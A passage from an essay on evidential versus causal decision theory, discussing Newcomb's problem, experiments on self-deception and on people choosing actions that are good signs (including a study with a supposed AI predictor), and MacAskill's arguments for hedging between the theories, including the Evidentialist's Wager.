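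Neal shows that you may do best to choose at random if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several. Suppose it runs 1,001 simulations and predicts the choice that most of them make, without penalising random choices. If every version of you independently takes one box with probability 0.6, most of the simulations will almost certainly take one box. The real participant then gets the million and a 40% chance of the extra $1,000.

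One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, in which you know that your choice can't affect the contents of the box. If Neal is right, taking one box from such a predictor isn't a conflict case, because you no longer believe that it makes things worse. The argument also depends on what the simulated participant wants. If they cared only about money that they could spend, they would have no reason to fill the real participant's box.

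## How people choose when a costly act is a good sign

In 1984 two psychologists gave real people a choice very similar to that of the imaginary woman deciding about a cold bath. In experiments like theirs, many people choose the painful or expensive act when it is a good sign. It is harder to tell whether they are reasoning according to EDT.

### An arm in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until they couldn't stand it. They then told the students that people are born with one of two kinds of heart, and that the worse kind brings a shorter and less healthy life. A doctor could supposedly tell which kind someone had from how exercise changed their tolerance of cold. Some students heard that tolerance rises after exercise in people with good hearts, and others heard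 that it falls. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, add that the students saw charts of how long people with each kind of heart live. The students then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arms back in the water.

Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed was healthy. Fatigue or practice can't explain this, since either would have changed tolerance in the same direction in both groups. But only the students who thought higher tolerance was a good sign faced a conflict case, because to get that sign they had to bear extra pain that would do nothing for their hearts. The others could get the good sign by taking their arm out sooner, which also hurt less.

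A Stanford University News Service release describes a religious parallel. Calvinists believed that God had chosen or rejected them at birth, so good works could be a sign of salvation but not a way to earn it. Quattrone and Tversky argued in 1985 that a Calvinist might still try harder to be good than a Catholic, because a single sin would be enough evidence that he wasn't among the chosen.

### Denying the effort

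Most of the students denied trying to change their result. Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), a popular account, puts the number at 29 of the 38 and reports that about 60% of those 29 concluded that their hearts were healthy. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis.

These denials matter because EDT recommends taking your arm out if you know that you would be bearing the extra pain on purpose. The supposed sign of a good heart was a change in how much cold a person can tolerate, not a decision to hold out for longer. If a student knows that she is deliberately keeping her arm in for another twenty seconds, those seconds are evidence of her determination, not of the state of her heart. Her knowledge screens off the result from her heart, as noticing the urge to bathe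 did in the tickle defence. Tversky called denying the effort "an essential step" towards concluding that you are in better health.

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, suggest that people manage this by dividing their belief between two explanations of what they do: that they choose it freely, and that something outside their conscious control produces it. On this account, they then shift weight between the explanations to suit themselves.

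In the bath example, EDT can recommend the bath even if the woman gives the second explanation little credence. Let w be her credence that her bathing is outside her control, in which case her conditional credences in the gene are 0.74 and 0.26. Suppose that bathing by free choice is no evidence about the gene, so that her credence stays at 0.5. The gap between her two credences is then 0.48w, and EDT recommends the bath when 100 × 0.48w is greater than 1, or when w is above about 0.02. But EDT uses the credence that her evidence supports, so wanting the result is not a reason to raise w.

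In Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment, women changed their tolerance of pain when this would be good news about their future skin quality, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. A second experiment found the same pattern when success at finding hidden pictures was supposed to show self-control. If the women had just been unsure how hard they were trying, we would expect errors in both directions, but the errors went in the direction that made the good news more believable.

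Precise feedback seems to prevent self-deception. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer asked people to track dots on a screen as fast as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. In four experiments, people deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague rather than in exact figures. Self-deception fits the effort ratings better than an explanation an evidentialist might offer, though both are possible. In that explanation, vague feedback leaves people honestly uncertain about how much they have altered their speed, so the result is still some evidence of their intelligence.

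Philosophers disagree about what self-deception involves. Quattrone and Tversky thought many of the students believed they hadn't tried to change their tolerance and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks self-deception doesn't require the second belief. A woman might enrol in law school because she wants her parents' love, yet sincerely think she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. Similarly, a student who wants a healthy heart and knows which result would indicate one might hold on longer without ever believing she was trying to. Most people also think they can't control their pain threshold, which makes it easier to deny having tried.

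Mijović-Prelec and Prelec answer that this attributes too much to motivation. Whatever shifts the student's tolerance has to register both her natural limit and the new one, so it must produce false evidence, not just interpret evidence in a flattering way. I don't think the comparison with EDT depends on who is right. On both accounts, the student is wrong about whether she was trying, and she bases her conclusion about her heart on that mistake.

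### Paying for relief

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also offer a model in which people get two kinds of utility from an act. One comes from its ordinary outcome. The other, which they call diagnostic utility, comes from what the act reveals about a trait that matters to the person and that she can't observe directly. The total is

utility of the outcome + λ × the sum, over every possible trait, of P(trait given the act) × the pleasure of discovering that trait

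where λ is the weight she gives to the second kind. Suppose that discovering she has the gene would give the woman 100 units of pleasure, and discovering that she lacks it would give her none. The bath then scores 74λ − 1 and staying dry scores 26λ. If λ is 0 she stays dry, as CDT recommends. If λ is 1 the scores are 73 and 26, exactly the evidential values, and she bathes whenever λ is above about 0.02.

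However, the 100 units now measure how she would feel on discovering that she has the gene, not how much good the gene does her. The bath does cause that feeling, so if a causalist would feel enough relief to make up for the chill, CDT recommends the bath too. The students in the cold water may therefore have been putting up with pain for peace of mind, rather than following EDT or a mistaken belief about their hearts. One way to tell these motives apart would be to ask what people would do if they were going to forget the whole episode immediately. Forgetting would remove the reason to bear the pain for someone who wanted relief, but not for someone following EDT.

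Shoppers may also pay for good news about themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite an unpublished study by Dhar and Wertenbroch, in which people were willing to pay relatively more for virtuous goods such as apples when indulgences such as cookies were also on offer. A possible reason is that choosing an apple shows self-control only if a cookie was available.

In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's experiment, people in a contest repeatedly judged how well they were doing. The judgements couldn't affect their performance, but financial incentives changed how much people deceived themselves. Moderate self-deceivers gained the most confidence. In the researchers' model, this is because people who know they are flattering themselves discount what they say, though they may keep saying it.

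### A vote as a sign of other votes

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates whether they would vote in an imaginary election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of student notes on the paper, describes the set-up. The electorate has four million supporters of each of two parties and four million independents. One group of students read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters voted in greater numbers would win.

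A single vote has the same causal effect in both stories. But in the second, a student's decision to vote is a sign that other supporters of her party will vote too, and therefore that the party will win. More students said they would vote after reading the second story than after reading the first. Their reasoning resembles that of someone who cooperates with her twin because her choice is evidence of what the twin will choose.

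Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion, and some of the students do seem to have had it. According to the notes, students who read the second story were also more likely to think that their decision would affect whether others voted. Anyone who believed that should vote under CDT too, if the expected benefit is large enough. An evidentialist can accept that she influences nobody and still count her vote as evidence of a good outcome. The students' answers don't show how many reasoned in each way. The notes also include the objection that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire.

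### Newcomb's problem with real money

In the experiment by Shafir and Tversky that Neal discusses, 65% of the 40 participants took one box and 35% took both. Neal questions whether it was a true Newcomb problem, and mentions Shafir and Tversky's suggestion that uncertainty itself may incline people to take one box. Someone might take both boxes if she knew whether the money was there, whatever the answer, but take only one if she didn't know. Someone following EDT would make the same choices, so this pattern can't show which explanation is correct. A better test would keep participants uncertain about the money but remove the predictor.

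Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, made that comparison. One box always held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing. Some participants heard that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled the second box accordingly, and others that a random device had determined the contents. The percentages who took one box were:

| | Random device | AI predictor |
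|---|---|---|
| First experiment (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second experiment (601 people), no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second experiment, interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% |

Uncertainty or confusion may explain why 15% to 26% of people gave up a dollar when nobody had predicted anything, but it can't explain the difference between the columns. In the last row, the people with an AI predictor first chatted with a language model, which asked about a recent purchase and about luck and regret. The model was instructed to end by telling them that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference to what they chose.

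The AI did not actually predict anyone's choice. In the first experiment it always forecast one box, so everyone who took one box got $3 and would have got $4 by taking both. Across the two experiments, people with an AI predictor earned less on average than they would have if everyone had taken both boxes: 10.7% less if the second box was always full, and 42.9% less if it was always empty.

Naito and Shirado interpret the results as a shift towards evidential reasoning. But with these prizes, the predictor must be more accurate than in the usual problem for EDT to recommend taking one box. If the predictor is right with probability R, taking one box has an evidential value of 3R and taking both has 1 + 3(1 − R), so R must be above 2/3. In the second experiment, people with an AI predictor estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are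 worth $2.14, so EDT recommends taking both.

Some people may have thought the AI was much more accurate than the average estimate. But if they were the ones following EDT, those who took one box should have given clearly higher estimates than those who took both, and the two groups' estimates didn't differ significantly. Naito and Shirado suggest that taking one box also requires "internal coherence", a tendency to act as one anticipates acting. I would conclude only that many people treat the forecast as somehow tied to their choice without considering how strong the tie is.

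People's beliefs about free will and determinism had no detectable association with what they chose, although philosophers have argued about how those beliefs bear on the problem. People who took one box tended to be more willing to take risks. They also tended to know more about AI, so ignorance of it doesn't seem to explain their choice.

In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds with feedback. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took one box got nothing. The share of this group taking one box fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last, twice the share with a random device in the earlier experiment. Across all participants, the average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, well below what EDT requires for taking one box. Some of those who took one box when the AI always predicted both may have hoped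 that it would eventually change its prediction, but that is a poor reason to give up a dollar under either theory.

Naito and Shirado also tried everyday versions on 303 people, with no money at stake. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job. It makes offers only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere, and you must decide whether to turn down an interview with another company you like equally well. Across three such stories, people chose the act that was a good sign but left them worse off 10.6% of the time when there was no predictor, 26.7% when the predictor was an AI and 36.6% when it was a human expert.

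### How philosophers answer

Specialists don't agree either. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* cites a 2009 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Of 931 responses on Newcomb's problem, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and 47.3% favoured neither answer. Among those who chose, about 60% favoured taking both.

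Neither the survey nor the experiments can establish which choice is rational. Even if most students decided not to study because they would either pass or fail anyway, their reasoning would be bad. A causalist can say that people who take one box are making a common mistake, and an evidentialist can say the same about philosophers who take both, but each needs an argument that doesn't depend on how many people agree.

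In the everyday stories, people were more willing to choose the act that was a good sign when a human expert had made the prediction than when an AI had. Under EDT, who made the prediction should matter only if the human seems more accurate, and under CDT it should not matter. Some participants' comments suggested that they found it more appropriate for a human expert to make such predictions. If a philosopher's reaction to Newcomb's problem also depends on how they feel about the predictor, that reaction is weak evidence for a theory of rational choice.

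## Choosing when unsure which theory is right

A person can reasonably face the two boxes undecided between EDT and CDT, since specialists remain divided. By 1993 Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, thought that nobody should be completely confident in either theory, and had noticed that people's judgements change with the sums in the boxes. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, describe the extremes. Someone who trusted dominance completely would take both boxes even if the transparent one held a single dollar, while someone who trusted EDT completely would leave the transparent box behind even if it held $790,000 and the predictor was right only 90% of the time.

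### Nozick's weights

Nozick proposed choosing the act with the highest decision value, a weighted sum:

w₁ × U(A) + w₂ × V(A) + w₃ × (the symbolic utility of A)

The weights on U and V measure how much force each kind of reason has, not a person's credence in each theory. In Nozick's view both theories are partly right, so a person would still need both weights even if the debate were settled.

Symbolic utility is the value an act has because of what it symbolises. Nozick's 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, give the example of a person who washes her hands because this symbolises being free of guilt. Nozick gives this value a separate term because it doesn't behave like an expected utility. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise the goal at all, let alone have a tenth of its symbolic value. Symbolic utility also differs from evidence. If cold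 baths symbolised vigour to the woman deciding whether to bathe, that would count in favour of bathing even after a test showed that she lacked the gene.

The proposal doesn't determine the weights, so two people could agree on every fact about the boxes and still weight U and V differently, with no way to tell who was right.

### Credences as weights

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call the strength of the reasons for an act, according to a given theory, its choiceworthiness. Some of them recommend the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average across theories, weighted by one's credence in each. The philosopher William MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, extends this approach to decision theories. If p is your credence in EDT and the rest of your credence is in CDT, an act scores

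p × V(A) + (1 − p) × U(A)

You should therefore take one box when p times the evidential gain is greater than (1 − p) times the causal loss. With the usual sums and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the gain is 900,000 − 101,000 = 799,000 and the loss is 1,000:

p × 799,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000

This is true when p is above 1/800, or 0.125%. Someone who is 99% sure of CDT should take one box.

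In any case where an act costs c in every state and is a sign of something worth L, the condition simplifies to

p × L × (the gap between the two conditional credences) > c

which is EDT's own condition with the gap multiplied by p. The thresholds for some earlier examples are:

| Act that is the better sign | Evidential gain | Causal loss | Credence in EDT needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | 799,000 | 1,000 | 0.125% |
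| Taking the cold bath | 47 | 1 | 2.1% |
| Not pressing the psychopath button | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Not smoking, in the lesion case | 5 | 1 | 16.7% |

On these figures, someone with a credence of 10% in EDT would not press the psychopath button but would smoke. Most people have both reactions, although EDT and CDT can each account for only one of them. MacAskill argues that we are hedging between the theories without noticing. But the same person would also get into the cold bath, which is harder to defend. The thresholds also depend on utilities that philosophers made up for other purposes.

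MacAskill also thinks that hedging weakens the intuitive case for EDT, because the opaque box's usual prize is so much larger than the transparent box's. Suppose a perfect predictor may have put $20 in the opaque box, and the transparent one holds $10. The evidential gain and the causal loss from taking one box are then both $10, so you should take one box only if you think EDT is more likely than not. MacAskill feels almost no inclination to take one box in this case. He begins to feel inclined to only when the opaque box might hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one, which lowers the required confidence in EDT to 5%.

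Schmidtz and Wright suggest a different reason why the amounts in the boxes matter. People are told that their choice can't affect the contents, but they don't quite believe it, and a million dollars is a lot to bet on someone's word. The arithmetic can't distinguish the two explanations, because CDT itself recommends one box when e × L × the gap is greater than c, where e is your credence that your choice does influence the contents. A credence of 0.125% is enough. MacAskill answers that one-boxing remains appealing when a million lives may be in the opaque box and ten thousand are certain in the other. But that raises the threshold only to 1%, and many people's credence is probably higher than that.

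### The Evidentialist's Wager

A dollar left behind in one room is a small matter. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), argue that for an altruist the stakes are usually much larger, because her choice is evidence about what a great many other people choose:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people accept EDT, so you should give it some credence even if you think CDT is more likely.
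2. If much more is at stake according to one theory, and your credence in it isn't too small, you should do what it recommends.
3. The values that the two theories assign to acts are comparable.
4. Many agents elsewhere face similar choices, and your choice is evidence about theirs. This raises the stakes for EDT and leaves them unchanged for CDT.
5. So an altruist should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be right.

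Their example replaces the money with medicine. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and otherwise none. According to EDT, taking only the opaque box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, so the evidential gain from leaving the transparent box is 8.8 lives, while the causal loss is the one life its dose would have saved.

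If your credence in EDT is only 1%, you should take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. The evidential gain would have to rise from 8.8 lives to 99 to change this. Suppose that distant people face the same choice, and that your taking one box is evidence that each of them is 1% more likely to do so. Each person then adds 0.088 lives to the evidential gain but nothing to the causal loss, because you can't influence what they do. With 1,025 such people, the gain reaches 99 lives.

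The argument applies only to altruists, because someone who cares only about her own boxes places no value on news about strangers' boxes. MacAskill and colleagues extend it to people who are unsure whether CDT or functional decision theory is right. It works for them only if the distant agents share the chooser's decision procedure, as twins in a prisoner's dilemma do.

### Whether the values share a scale

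Nobody has found an agreed way to compare moral theories, for example to weigh five deaths according to a consequentialist against one broken rule according to a Kantian. EDT and CDT look easier to compare because they use the same utilities and differ only in the probabilities they attach to them, so a life saved is worth as much in V as in U.

This holds even for philosophers who think that utilities only summarize a person's preferences. EDT and CDT disagree about her preferences on the supposition that she performs a particular act, but they agree about her preferences when she supposes nothing. Joyce proved that her utilities can be derived from the preferences she has when she supposes nothing.

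One could worry that this choice of scale unfairly favours EDT. A similar problem arises between total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians, who want to maximise the average. If the two theories are put on a scale where they agree about a world with one inhabitant, an extra unit of welfare for each of a billion people counts a billion times more under the total theory, which will then almost always outweigh the average theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes favours CDT. For example, you can take a box with $10,000 for charity along with another that may hold $20,000, or take only the second, and the predictor is again 99% reliable. The evidential gain from leaving the $10,000 is $9,600. If you also have an evil twin who always chooses as you do, but plays for half the money and gives it to a cause that undoes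 the charity's work, the evidential gain falls to $4,800 while the causal loss stays at $10,000. The credence in EDT needed for taking one box therefore rises from 51% to 68%.

One could instead rescale each theory so that the difference between its best and worst act always counts the same. The wager would then fail, but the reason for hedging would also disappear, because a million lives at stake according to one theory would matter no more than a stick of gum at stake according to the other.

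### Whether distant agents choose as you do

To estimate the number of distant agents, MacAskill and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. If one person in a million faced such a choice, and your choice shifted the probability that each would choose as you do by 1%, the evidential gain would be about 880 million lives. A credence in EDT of slightly over one in a billion would then be enough to favour the act EDT recommends.

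The tickle defence also applies to this correlation. If you already know how you are inclined to choose, and how people like you tend to reason, your final choice adds little to what you know about strangers. But a large population makes up for this. Even if the shift were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the gain across ten billion people would still be 88,000 lives.

The direction of the correlation matters more. Some distant agents may tend to take both boxes when you take one. Others may reason exactly as you do but want the opposite of what you want, so their success is bad for you. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if the helpful and harmful kinds were equally common, and that the stakes for EDT will be high whichever kind is more common.

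That isn't quite enough, because V depends on what the agent believes. If she has no idea which kind is in the majority, the possible good news and the possible bad news cancel out in her expectations, however unequal the real numbers are. She needs some reason to think one kind is more common, and she has a few. She is one example of an agent with her values, and creatures that evolved as we did probably tend to prefer happiness to suffering. When the numbers are so large, the wager requires her to think one kind only slightly more likely to be in the majority. But then a doctor choosing between boxes of medicine would be acting on a hunch about the values of minds she will never meet, and the opposite hunch would reverse the advice.

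Counting distant agents can also change what EDT recommends. If the homeowner who received the letter about termites considers only herself, EDT recommends paying, because paying is good news worth $999,000. But suppose other homeowners are certain to follow the same policy as she does, 1% of houses have termites, and she cares about everyone's losses equally. A policy of paying costs each of the others an extra $990 on average, so if there are more than about 1,009 of them, EDT recommends refusing. Likewise, the prisoner John's payments would be evidence that distant prisoners were wasting their money, but wouldn't be evidence of how their coins landed. So the wager doesn't commit an altruist to the advice that made EDT look worst.

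### When a tiny credence decides

The premise about hedging applies to credences that "aren't very different", but the example uses credences of 1% and 99%. With larger populations, the smaller credence can be far below 1%. If the universe is infinite, any credence above zero is enough.

If infinitely many copies of you each save ten lives, or each save one, the total is infinite either way, so EDT seems to favour neither act. MacAskill and colleagues therefore adopt a rule from Frank Arntzenius, which compares the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. One act is better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the region grows, the evidential gain from taking one box grows without limit, while the causal loss remains one life.

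Oddly, moving people around can change which act the rule favours, even if everyone stays exactly as well off as before. If the population were rearranged so that the people nearest you were those saved by agents who choose the opposite of what you choose, the rule would now favour taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues admit this, and they limit their claim about an infinite universe to people who want to avoid saying that most infinite worlds can't be compared.

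Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it always prefers some tiny chance of a large enough good to a sure thing. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and argues for a more moderate view. On that view, the wager would presumably stop working once the credence in EDT was small enough. But *Against Anti-Fanaticism* proves that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism while accepting that preferences never run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle, and the principle that any outcome could be better or worse. It recommends an intermediate position.

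The wager has drawn little published discussion. The online repository PhilArchive lists two works that cite it, one about infinite value and one about fanaticism. For someone with a credence of 10% or 20% in EDT, fanaticism is irrelevant, and the weaker premise is the direction of the correlation.

### A rule for choosing the rule

A causalist may deny that she should hedge at all, on the grounds that if CDT is correct, she ought to do what it recommends despite any doubts she has about it. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty. CDT is indifferent, because taking an empty box adds nothing, but EDT strongly favours taking only the other box. Even someone who is 90% sure of CDT has nothing to lose by doing so. They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is right and costs $5. According to either theory, buying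 the book is a waste because one could act correctly without it, yet refusing to buy it seems reckless when ten lives are at stake.

These cases make hedging attractive but don't show how to hedge. The credences in the weighted average could be unconditional, as in CDT, or conditional on the act, as in EDT. The difference matters only if an act is evidence about which theory is correct. MacAskill constructs such a case, in which Sophie faces a nearly perfect predictor. The transparent box will save one million lives, and the opaque box will save two million if it isn't empty. Sophie is almost sure that the opaque box is full, but if she took both boxes, she would become almost sure that it was empty.

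| | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 2 million | 2 million |
| Take both boxes | 1 million | 3 million |

Her credence in EDT is 0.51. She also thinks that she is typical and that typical people's choices are good evidence about which theory is right, so taking both boxes would lower her credence in EDT to 0.4. With unconditional weights, taking both scores 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million, and she should take one box. With conditional weights, taking both scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million, and she should take both. So the evidential way of hedging leads her to save a million fewer lives than the causal way. MacAskill counts this against the evidential approach in general. An evidentialist can reject the set-up, since the popularity of a choice is poor evidence that it is rational.

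A harder problem is that Sophie could also be unsure whether to hedge. Some philosophers think that a person should follow whichever theory she finds most likely. Someone with a credence of 1% in EDT would then take both boxes, however many distant agents chose as she did. If Sophie is undecided between that rule and averaging, she needs a third rule to choose between them, and if she is unsure about that one, a fourth. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. Averaging over the two rules would again let the high stakes determine her choice, but she would have a reason to do that only if she already accepted averaging.
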